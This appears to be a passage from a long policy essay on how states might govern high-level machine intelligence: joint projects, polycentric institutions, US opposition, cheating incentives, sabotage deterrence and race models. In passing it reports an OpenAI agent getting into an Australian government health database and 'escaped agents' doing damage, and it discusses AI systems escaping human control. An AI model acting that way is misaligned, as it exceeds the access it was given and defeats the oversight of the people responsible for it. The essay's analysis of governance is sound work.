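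Cihon and colleagues cite the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate as a precedent for a small group of major economies. The United States led the partnership, which it founded in 2006 with Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. The six countries produced about half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Cihon and colleagues report that some scholars claim the partnership helped climate governance, because it got round the deadlock in the UN negotiations and won non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

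The partnership had the right members, but it set no binding targets for emissions and closed in 2011. It shows that powers which reject a universal treaty may still join a smaller group, but not that they will accept stricter rules there. The critical-mass argument depends on both. The partnership's members mostly shared cleaner technology, which put none of them at a disadvantage, whereas a state that slows down in a development race could lose its lead.

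### Building advanced AI together

States would give up less by joining a joint project than by renouncing HLMI, because members would share the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which great powers held back a powerful military technology without a substitute for it. Proposals for a joint project follow three main models, which differ in who controls the work and what happens to work outside the project.

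| Model | Who votes | Who pays | Who gets access | Rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Each member state has one vote | Member states, roughly in proportion to national income | Everyone, through published results | Continue |
| Exclusive consortium | Member states jointly | Member states jointly | Signatories share the benefits | Members ban them |
| Intelsat | Members, in proportion to their investment | Members, in proportion to their use of the system | Any country, for a fee | Members must first consult the organisation |

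People use the phrase "CERN for AI", a reference to the European particle physics laboratory, to mean different things. Some want a public laboratory with enough computing power to compete with AI companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), considers a narrower version, in which states pool money for safety research and give the researchers access to advanced models. It warns that companies might refuse that access, and that the project could draw safety researchers away from them. Either version would leave private developers free to carry on, so neither would end the race. Publishing everything, as CERN does, would also be dangerous for a laboratory close to HLMI, because its papers would help every rival.

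Andrea Miotti, who now campaigns for a prohibition, proposed the exclusive model in 2023 with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. Miotti, Hausenloy and Dennis set aside the question of whether states would agree to this.

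Emery-Xu and colleagues call such an arrangement an International Monopoly and say that many scholars and policymakers preferred one for nuclear technology in the 1940s. They think it might erode national sovereignty but would need less invasive monitoring than a system of limits. The less invasive monitoring makes sense because inspectors would only have to establish that no other large project exists, not judge whether each permitted project was following the rules. They think it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a verification regime or a non-proliferation regime is most feasible.

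The third and least familiar model is Intelsat, an organisation that states founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that it is a better model for AI than CERN, because AI, like satellite communication, is valuable commercially as well as strategically. They conclude that both the United States and its allies did better through Intelsat than if the United States had acted alone.

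The United States began with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed its agreement and a further 12.5 percentage points from other members, so it could block them but not pass them alone. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped any one member's vote on the governing board at 40%. This design is attractive for HLMI because it lets a leading power begin with a large share and give some of it up as others invest. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network. If China did the same with HLMI, the joint project would merge the developers on one side, but the race between the two sides would continue.

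Unlike a member of a shared satellite system, a member that received a complete copy of HLMI could modify it or start its own project with it. Members would therefore probably have to use it remotely, through an interface that the project controlled. The system would then be in data centres on some state's territory, and if that state seized them during a dispute, the other members' votes would matter very little. Dividing the hardware or the access keys among several members could make a seizure harder. But any joint project would still be building HLMI, and might do so sooner by pooling chips and staff.

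### Whether outsiders would see a cartel

States outside the group could fairly object that its members are limiting competition for their own benefit. The members would keep the most valuable technology in the world, decide who else may have it, and justify this on safety grounds. Krasodomski (2026) has a related worry about companies. *Is AI really getting out of control?* argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become an excuse for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

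Resentment could also lead excluded states to host developers who want to escape the rules, or to join a rival group. China has already launched an organisation of its own. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and by China could split technical standards and disrupt the supply of AI products.

Supporters of a small group reply that a universal agreement is not achievable, and that outsiders gain from a safer race even if they have no vote. They also say that a small group can admit more members later. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer began in 1987 with a few dozen signatories and now includes every member of the United Nations. It restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with states that stayed out, and from 1990 it paid poorer members' costs of switching to alternatives. An agreement on HLMI could attract members in a similar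 way, by offering chips, cheap access to AI services and a share of the profits to any state that accepted its inspections.

The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent for expanding membership, but its members had less reason to keep others out. Industry had substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals, and no member lost power when another joined. A state that held HLMI might lose a great deal by sharing it. A promise to admit others later would also be hard to enforce once HLMI existed, because the members would then need the outsiders much less. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask that the founding agreement set out the conditions of entry and their share of the benefits.

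## The case for many overlapping institutions

States outside a small group of leading powers could help govern AI from the start if there were several institutions with different members. Supporters of such a regime complex would give each institution its own task, such as assessing the science or setting technical standards, and put none in charge of the others. Most of these supporters write about AI in general, however, so some of their arguments may not apply to high-level machine intelligence.

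### Polycentric governance

The theory behind this view comes from research on American cities. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued that metropolitan areas could benefit from having many governments, large and small, side by side, an arrangement many scholars in the 1950s had considered chaotic. Their reason was that public services differ in scale, so no one size of government suits them all. A police patrol affects a few streets, for example, while a crime laboratory can serve a whole region. A system with many centres of decision is called polycentric. Vincent Ostrom later specified that the centres act independently but adjust to one another "within a general system of rules".

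Elinor Ostrom's *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) extended the idea to global warming. Ostrom, a political scientist who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics, thought it unreasonable to wait for a worldwide agreement when cities, firms and households could already cut emissions and learn from one another's results. She also warned against relying on one large authority with one model of the problem. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland predicted that the cod stock would soon collapse. The Canadian government insisted that its model was correct, and the stock collapsed in 1992. But Ostrom did not reject global policies. She acknowledged that when only some places restrict emissions, polluters may move elsewhere, and some governments will benefit from others' efforts while making none themselves.

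Because institutions have different members, skills and powers, supporters expect each to leave the work it can't do to one that can. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) gives examples: the United Nations can offer legitimacy, the World Trade Organization has established trade mechanisms, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has expertise in writing standards.

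At least once, one international institution has already built on another's work on AI. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), a Brookings Institution article, describes how the G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The OECD, which unlike the G7 has a permanent staff, then built a system for companies to report on how they apply the code. Such a smooth handover may not be typical. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than a hundred AI institutions, which found that their functions differed only weakly.

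### Why several bodies might do better than one

Kerry and colleagues call attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to such a new and fast-changing technology. Part of their reasoning is that nobody can know in advance which rules will work while the abilities of new models remain so hard to predict.

Several bodies can try different rules at the same time. Turbov compared how regional bodies try to make AI decisions accountable. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum relies on human officials who keep the final say, while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. If one method works badly, the failure affects one region, and the others can learn from it. A single body would have to try the methods one after another or choose one without testing the others.

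Cihon and colleagues point out that a decentralised regime is also less likely to fail completely, because all its institutions would have to break down, or stop adapting, at the same time. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, although rich companies and states can afford to send people to every forum.

How much protection overlapping institutions provide depends on whether they do the same job or different ones. If there were five bodies, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, and any one could do the whole job, the chance of complete failure would be 1 in 100,000. If each had a separate and necessary task, the chance that at least one task went undone would be about 41%. The more the bodies specialise, the less they can stand in for one another, though supporters often claim the benefits of both overlap and specialisation. Their failures would also be correlated, because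 one quarrel between Washington and Beijing could paralyse several of them at once.

With separate institutions, states can join the ones they accept and leave one without leaving the rest. China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, but not the one from the following summit in Seoul. Groups of willing states can also act quickly. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, governments had produced the G7 code, the Bletchley declaration and a set of voluntary commitments from leading American companies. None of these was binding, so they don't show that informal groups can agree as quickly on limits as they did on principles.

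Different tasks need different members. Poor countries need a say in how the benefits of AI reach them, but they have little to contribute to talks about American and Chinese military systems. Company engineers are useful on a committee on testing methods, but they have a conflict of interest on one that decides whether their employer may train a model.

### How the work might be divided

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was an early attempt to turn these arguments into a plan. It divides governance into four functions and considers which existing institutions could serve as models for each.

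| Function | Who would take part | Possible models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Experts from rich and poor countries, with access to companies' latest models | The UN's climate science panel | The climate panel reports only every six to seven years |
| Standards | All states for basic standards, like-minded states for stricter ones | The UN's civil aviation agency; the Financial Action Task Force | AI affects every industry, and rival groups may set rival standards |
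| Sharing of benefits | Rich and poor states, development banks, companies and charities | The vaccine alliance Gavi; the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | States that dislike one supplier's conditions can turn to another |
| Security | Major powers first, with more states in early-warning systems | The IAEA; export-control groups; military hotlines | AI spreads more easily than nuclear material, and the leading powers are racing |

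The Financial Action Task Force is the most encouraging of these models for spreading a club's rules beyond its members. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks then tend to reduce their business there, so states outside the club have a reason to comply. An equivalent for AI could rate countries on how well they supervise developers.

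Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment accept that overlapping institutions risk gaps, duplicated work and forum shopping. They expected scientific assessment to come first and security to be the hardest. Events since 2024 support this prediction. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, while agreements between the United States and China still don't limit anyone's training of models. This order is awkward for governing high-level machine intelligence, because security matters most and institutions are slowest to provide it.

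Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on centralisation, set out a fuller version of the approach in the book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) reports that Maas considers a dense, polycentric system more realistic than one overarching institution. Treaties and agencies already govern trade, human rights, telecommunications and aviation, and any new AI rules will have to fit among them. Maas also considers such a system better because it can adapt faster as AI changes. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas adds that states have often suddenly changed what they will accept in governing a technology, and could do so again.

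The book proposes that governments actively manage overlapping institutions. They would study where a new regime comes from and whether it is politically viable, map the institutions that already exist, track whether these are drifting apart or merging, assess the effects, and then work out how to make the whole system more coherent. Rayón-Viña objects that Maas says little about who gains and loses from each reform, or why those who benefit from secrecy and speed would agree to restrain themselves. Getting them to agree is the main problem an institution has to solve in a development race.

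### Whether the arguments carry over to HLMI

Much of this writing concerns how people use AI, not whether anyone should build a more powerful system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats incompatible national rules as a fact companies must live with. But it is about the adoption of AI in places such as banks and hospitals, "as opposed to infrastructure like chips or data centers", which a developer needs to build HLMI. Similarly, Turbov found that across 1,041 policy documents, international bodies converged on priorities such as data protection, retraining workers and uses of AI in health, but limits on the development of HLMI are not among the priorities Turbov lists.

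The deeper difficulty is that people may have no chance to learn from a mistake if a system escapes human control. Ostrom wrote, "Without trial and error, learning cannot occur," but people could still correct the errors that supporters describe. The collapse of the cod was a disaster for fishing villages, yet Canada could stop the fishing and revise its model. Kerry and colleagues offer the internet as proof that governance without a central authority can last, but they concede that engineers later had to add security that the original design lacked.

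Separate efforts also add up more reliably in climate policy than in HLMI governance. Every tonne of carbon a city avoids emitting helps a little, whatever other cities do, and residents may get cleaner air and lower bills. With HLMI, one careless developer could cancel out everyone else's caution, and a country that holds back may lose its lead. The incentives Ostrom found for acting early and locally are therefore much weaker for HLMI.

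Supporters can fairly reply that a central body can make irreversible mistakes too, and that it would apply them everywhere. If it based its limits on computing power after developers had found a way to need much less of it, computing power would be a poor measure of danger, and there might be no rival institution to notice. Much of the learning can also take place before HLMI arrives. Different bodies could now compare ways to test models or detect an escape, using weaker systems whose failures people can survive. The central body that critics have in mind does not exist, and refusing to use imperfect institutions while waiting for a perfect one would repeat the mistake that Ostrom saw in climate policy.

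This reply works well for inspection methods but badly for limits on training. Two inspection teams that use different techniques may catch what one would miss. But if two authorities set different ceilings, developers can work under the looser one. Experience with weaker systems will also help only if its lessons still apply to HLMI and the forecasts of a year or two are wrong.

Ostrom's theory allows for this distinction. She thought larger units were better at handling services with large-scale effects, and an uncontrolled HLMI would affect the whole world. A common limit on development could also serve as the "general system of rules" within which independent bodies adjust to one another. City governments already had such a system in national law and the courts, but states working on HLMI have nothing comparable. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes a similar distinction, reserving coordination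 for dangers such as catastrophic concentrations of power and leaving societies free to experiment with the rest.

### What could stay dispersed

Centralisation would probably make scientific assessment worse. If only one panel advised governments, they could not easily tell whether it was too relaxed or too alarmed. Separate panels could work from the same evidence, and their disagreements would show the body that sets limits where its knowledge was weak. The panels would still need access to companies' unreleased models, which a central agreement could guarantee.

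National AI safety institutes could develop their own tests and look for weaknesses in one another's, so that a developer could not pass just by training a model to do well on a single known test. The institutes would need to share only the pass mark for permission to go further. Inspections could overlap too. In the European Union, the IAEA and the European nuclear agency Euratom both inspect civil nuclear sites, although they coordinate their visits.

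Rules for everyday uses can remain with the bodies that know each field, such as aviation regulators for aircraft and health agencies for drugs and devices. These bodies' mistakes can be serious but are usually correctable, so the case for experiments fully applies.

Many institutions could also share out the benefits of advanced AI, because a development bank, a regional fund and an alliance like those that supply vaccines would reach different people. Each could decide whom to help and how, provided that all of them withheld the most capable systems from states that broke the limits on development. If some suppliers offered advanced AI to any state, states could take the technology and ignore the limits.

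## The case against international control

Any plan for an international body on HLMI has to deal with the United States, whose companies lead the field and whose government rejects the idea outright. Opponents often combine several arguments that need separate answers. Some think American leadership is the safest outcome. Others expect rivals to cheat, fear the power of a world regulator, or doubt that an institution can settle a conflict between great powers.

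### The American position

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that he likened warnings about AI to warnings about the climate, arguing that the people who had said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years were now saying the same of AI. But the 2018 UN report he had in mind estimated that warming would pass 1.5 degrees in about 12 years, not that it would kill everyone, and scientists now expect warming to pass that level within the next few years. The comparison therefore does little to discredit the people warning about AI.

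Trump also gave an economic reason, saying he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". However, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice.

American governments used to be friendlier to international work on AI. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley declaration and led a UN resolution on AI.

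The US position changed in 2025. Early that year the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's non-binding declaration. In its AI Action Plan that July, the second Trump administration complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The United States used similar words to explain its vote against a UN resolution on military AI. Kratsios repeated the message at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, 2026, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*).

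The administration objects more to institutions with authority over AI than to cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that he also saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure. The incident channel with China fits this approach. Kratsios repeated this distinction at the Security Council in September, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

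Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the administration and its allies as isolated in this view. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) noted that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Washington and Beijing differ less on binding rules. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that neither backed a call for compulsory safety rules for the most capable systems, which more than 20 heads of state and government, most of them from Europe, made shortly before the September speeches.

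### Whether one country's lead is safer

A government far ahead of its rivals can pause for tests without losing the race. It also answers to its own courts and voters. An international body might give a veto to governments that use AI to watch their own citizens, and the Action Plan's complaint about surveillance standards gives this concern some support.

The administration also thinks it can spread common rules without a treaty. It wants other countries to build on American chips and models so that American standards become the norm. In June Helberg promoted partnerships among free-market economies under the name "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Countries that depend on American suppliers would have a strong reason to follow American rules, and those rules would not have to wait for UN agreement.

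This argument depends on how long the lead is and what the leader does with it. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed Kratsios's 2025 speech as a statement that the United States would lead "in perpetuity", but Scher and colleagues estimate that the US lead over China was then only about six months. Companies sometimes use part of their lead for caution. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic had recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

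A government that doubts the danger has little reason to ask for more safeguards. In his 2025 speech, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has said that safety is up to the developers and that the fears are "becoming a panic". National leadership could still be safer under a government that took the risk seriously, but the argument for it depends on having such a government.

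A national lead also doesn't confine accidents to the leading country. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia has no vote on how the United States supervises OpenAI. If a more capable system escaped, other countries would share the harm with no say in the precautions.

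### Whether rivals would cheat

An agreement could leave the world worse off if honest states slowed development while a dishonest one continued in secret. Biological weapons provide a precedent. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, which provided for no routine inspections, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

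The temptation to cheat would be greater with HLMI because the prize is so large. Suppose that, compared with complying, a state gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if inspectors catch it in time, which they do with probability p. The state should expect to lose by cheating only if pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which means p must be greater than G/(G + L). When the gain and loss are equal, inspectors need to catch more than half of cheats. When the gain is 19 times the loss, they need to catch more than 95%. If HLMI brought lasting dominance over every rival, hardly any penalty would be large enough to make up for weak inspections.

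Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks international AI inspections are practically impossible. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he pointed out that states may keep their most advanced work secret, that AI has both civilian and military uses, and that it spreads quickly into many other systems. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could police every use of AI, but they are weaker objections to a limit on large training runs, which are harder to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. However, better methods would make smaller and less visible projects dangerous too.

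States can also reduce what a cheat stands to gain. If the honest parties keep their chips and staff, they can resume work when they discover a violation, and the cheat gains only the time before discovery. But the cheat keeps its chips too, which is also a drawback of the draft treaty. A cheat also risks losing control of its own system, though that will deter only leaders who believe in the risk. Dario Amodei has suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, alongside verification systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A state would gain much less by cheating on such a ban than by winning a race to HLMI.

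### Relying on the threat of sabotage

States that expect others to cheat on an agreement might rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

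Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has good reason to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds, because the rival could then dictate terms, or could endanger everyone by losing control of its system. A rival that expects sabotage has good reason not to begin. They think the major powers are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

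The threat works only if each state can recognise a dangerous project in time. The clearest warning sign would be a rival handing AI research over to AI systems that then rapidly improve their successors. Analysts can find data centres by satellite and track chip purchases, but only spies or hackers are likely to learn what a developer is training and how much of its research is automated.

The threats escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as having an insider corrupt a training run. A state could then openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre or its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They also want data centres built far from cities, and they favour inspections that use AI to help check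 a project without exposing its secrets.

Critics have focused on how well states could monitor AI development. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state watching chips and buildings could miss an advance that came from better algorithms. A false alarm could also lead one nuclear-armed state to attack another over a harmless project.

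David Abecassis of MIRI, who also worked on the draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer red lines. A rival has to know what will provoke an attack, and the other side has to see the violation in time to act. The automation of research is a poor red line because it happens gradually inside companies, and by the time outsiders are sure of it, the decisive progress may be weeks away.

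The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. A state with missile submarines can absorb an attack and then retaliate, so it does not need to act on an uncertain warning. Sabotage works only if it is done pre-emptively, so a government that waits for better evidence may wait too long, and this creates pressure to strike early. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, since a developer can keep copies of a model elsewhere and move the work to hardened or scattered sites.

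Deterrence needs no treaty, and it may restrain leaders who would never accept an inspector. But it works better with a written limit, so that both sides know what counts as a violation, and with agreed inspections, which reduce false alarms. A treaty would provide both. The draft treaty already allows sabotage and bombing as last resorts. Threats of sabotage therefore look more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one.

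### The power of the controller

A body able to halt AI everywhere would need to know where every large cluster of chips was, gain access to it, and make its owner switch it off, even if the owner were a major government. Even if the body's founders used that authority well, their successors might not. A faction that captured the body could ban everyone else's systems and quietly exempt its own.

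People can sometimes escape from a bad national government, and other countries can resist it. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government would last longer than a totalitarian state because its subjects would have no freer countries to compare it with. An AI regulator would normally have far less power than a world government, but exclusive control of HLMI might give it similar power if HLMI gave its owner overwhelming military and economic strength.

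An international body could also serve private interests without becoming a tyranny. Cihon and colleagues warn that the qualities that make a central institution powerful also make its capture more damaging, and cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed measures for American law that include compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but start-ups cannot. He added that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

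Sacks is right that a fixed cost burdens a small company more, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules. But he was talking about a national law, and his objection applies to an international body only if its rules cover small developers. A limit on very large training runs would mostly restrict the largest companies. The draft treaty, for example, exempts small training runs. The drawback of an exemption is that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Big companies also have a large role in the present arrangement. In September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they police themselves.

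The broader fear of concentrated power is harder to answer, and how serious it is depends on what the body controls. An inspectorate that can only report violations has little power to abuse. An authority that can close data centres has much more, and a joint project that owns the only HLMI has the most. Safeguards such as courts, fixed terms and a requirement that several governments agree before the body acts would limit abuse, but that requirement would also let any one of those governments block action against itself.

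Power could also become concentrated without an international body, since a race to HLMI could end with one company or government in control of it and no agreed limits on what it may do. At the Security Council, Yoshua Bengio named concentration of power as one of the three main threats from advanced AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The fear of a world regulator is therefore a better argument for keeping its powers narrow than for leaving the race unregulated.

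### A conflict between states

The most basic objection is that rivalry between states drives the race, and a new organisation would not remove that rivalry. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that centralisation "may amount to solving the wrong problem", because the difficulty may be geopolitical rather than structural. They point to attempts to ban autonomous weapons and to write a convention on cyberwarfare, which states leading in those technologies had broadly opposed. A central body might leave such struggles unchanged and add another layer of complexity.

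Trying to create an international body could even do harm, because governments have limited time for AI and years of bargaining over voting rules and headquarters would use up much of it. Negotiations might also move away from bodies with relevant experience. Here Cihon and colleagues draw on Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar and former head of the UN biodiversity convention's secretariat. In *The Perils of Centralizing Global Environmental Governance* (2000), Juma criticised plans for a central environmental organisation as a distraction from more urgent problems and an outdated way of thinking about institutions.

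Environmental negotiators had existing treaties to rely on. No international body has comparable experience with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so a new one would take less away from established work. Attention spent on creating it could still be wasted, especially if HLMI is only a few years away.

The strength of the wrong-problem argument depends on what the rivals want. If two governments race only because neither trusts the other, an institution can help, since inspections and early warnings address the mistrust. But if one government would rather dominate than be safe alongside an equal, better information will not change that preference.

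The public evidence about Washington and Beijing is mixed. Trump told the General Assembly that he would make sure the United States wins superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). China supports governance through the UN, but the CSIS analysts think its leaders do so partly to blunt American leadership and gain influence. Both positions suggest a contest for advantage. Yet the two governments have agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, which makes sense only if each sees some dangers that it cannot handle by winning that contest.

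Interests can also change during a negotiation. Cihon and colleagues note that linking one issue to another may affect political will. The United States could, for example, relax some controls on chip exports in return for inspections, giving Chinese leaders a reason to accept limits they would otherwise refuse. The governments themselves would have to strike such a bargain, and an organisation founded without one would have little to enforce.

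## Would the leading powers accept strict rules?

An agreement on HLMI would have to be acceptable to the United States and China, and strict terms might drive them away. Cihon and colleagues see this as a dilemma for any central body, which can have strict rules or wide membership but probably not both. The seriousness of the dilemma depends on what a state gains by staying out, which is easier to see with a simple mathematical model of the race.

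### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

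A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. This is less odd than it sounds, because a company can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the remaining problems are. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives

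s = μ/(ne),

or s = 1 if μ is at least ne.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at s = 0.5 and five teams at s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. All five teams would do better if they all chose total safety, because each would then have an expected payoff of 0.2. At s = 0.2, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning with an AI that works one time in five, so its expected payoff is only 0.04.

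Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

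In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind risks losing its lead if it is careful. An international body could therefore increase the danger if it told each side how close the other was without also fixing the precautions both must take.

### What a treaty changes in the model

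States could reduce the number of teams (n) by merging projects, reduce the enmity between teams (e) by sharing the benefits, or agree on a higher safety level than any team would choose alone. Armstrong and colleagues mention all three options. They don't calculate how well a safety agreement would hold, but one can do so from their assumptions.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both keep to total safety, each team's expected payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. But a team that trusts the other to comply does best by secretly lowering its own safety to about 0.82. Its chance of winning then rises to two-thirds and its payoff to 0.54, while the other team's payoff falls to 0.33. Cheating adds only 0.04 to a team's payoff, much less than the 0.25 the treaty adds, so a modest penalty would deter it if inspectors were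 likely to catch it.

Now suppose there are five teams, and four of them commit to total safety. The fifth does best with a safety level of about 0.61, and wins 59% of the time. The chance of disaster is about 23%, compared with 80% without a treaty, so an incomplete treaty can still do a lot of good. But the outsider's payoff is 0.36 and each member's is 0.10, whereas all five would get 0.20 if the outsider joined. Every team therefore prefers having a treaty to having none, but would most like to be the only team outside it.

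These figures show the direction of the incentives and are not forecasts. The model gives every team the same prospects and the same enmity, although two countries are well ahead. Its teams choose only once, while real developers watch each other and adjust. In the model only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's escaped agents did damage long before anyone had built HLMI. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, and it leaves out enmity above 1, where a government would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

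The model's most important omission may be disagreement about the danger. Every team in the model knows that it is taking a risk of 1 − s. A government that thinks the warnings are exaggerated believes its s is already close to 1, so it sees little benefit in a treaty that would raise s. New evidence of danger might change such a government's position more than better treaty terms would.

### Why strict treaties are hard to keep

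There is no world police force to make states keep their promises, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member does better by complying than by leaving or cheating. The economist Scott Barrett developed this idea for environmental treaties. A small example shows why it leads to pessimism.

Ten states share a polluted sea. A state that stops polluting loses 5, and every state, including that one, gains 2, so no state will stop alone. If three states stop together, each gains 6 and loses 5. If one of them left, the other two would gain only 4 each and would start polluting again, so nobody leaves. A fourth member would net 8 − 5 = 3, but it would get 6 by leaving while the other three kept to the treaty. The treaty therefore stays at three members, each better off by 1, although each state would be better off by 15 if all ten took part.

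*Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) reports that in such models, usually only small groups are stable, and they achieve little. It also notes that some real agreements have more members and achieve more than the models predict.

Barrett separates this kind of problem from weakest-link problems, in which the result depends on whoever does least. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because any country that still had the virus could have reinfected the others. No state can free-ride on such an effort, since dropping out destroys the benefit for itself too. If HLMI were purely a weakest-link problem, Washington and Beijing would need little more than confidence in each other. The potential harm fits that description, because one escaped system could affect everyone, but a state that breaks the agreement might still gain by winning the race.

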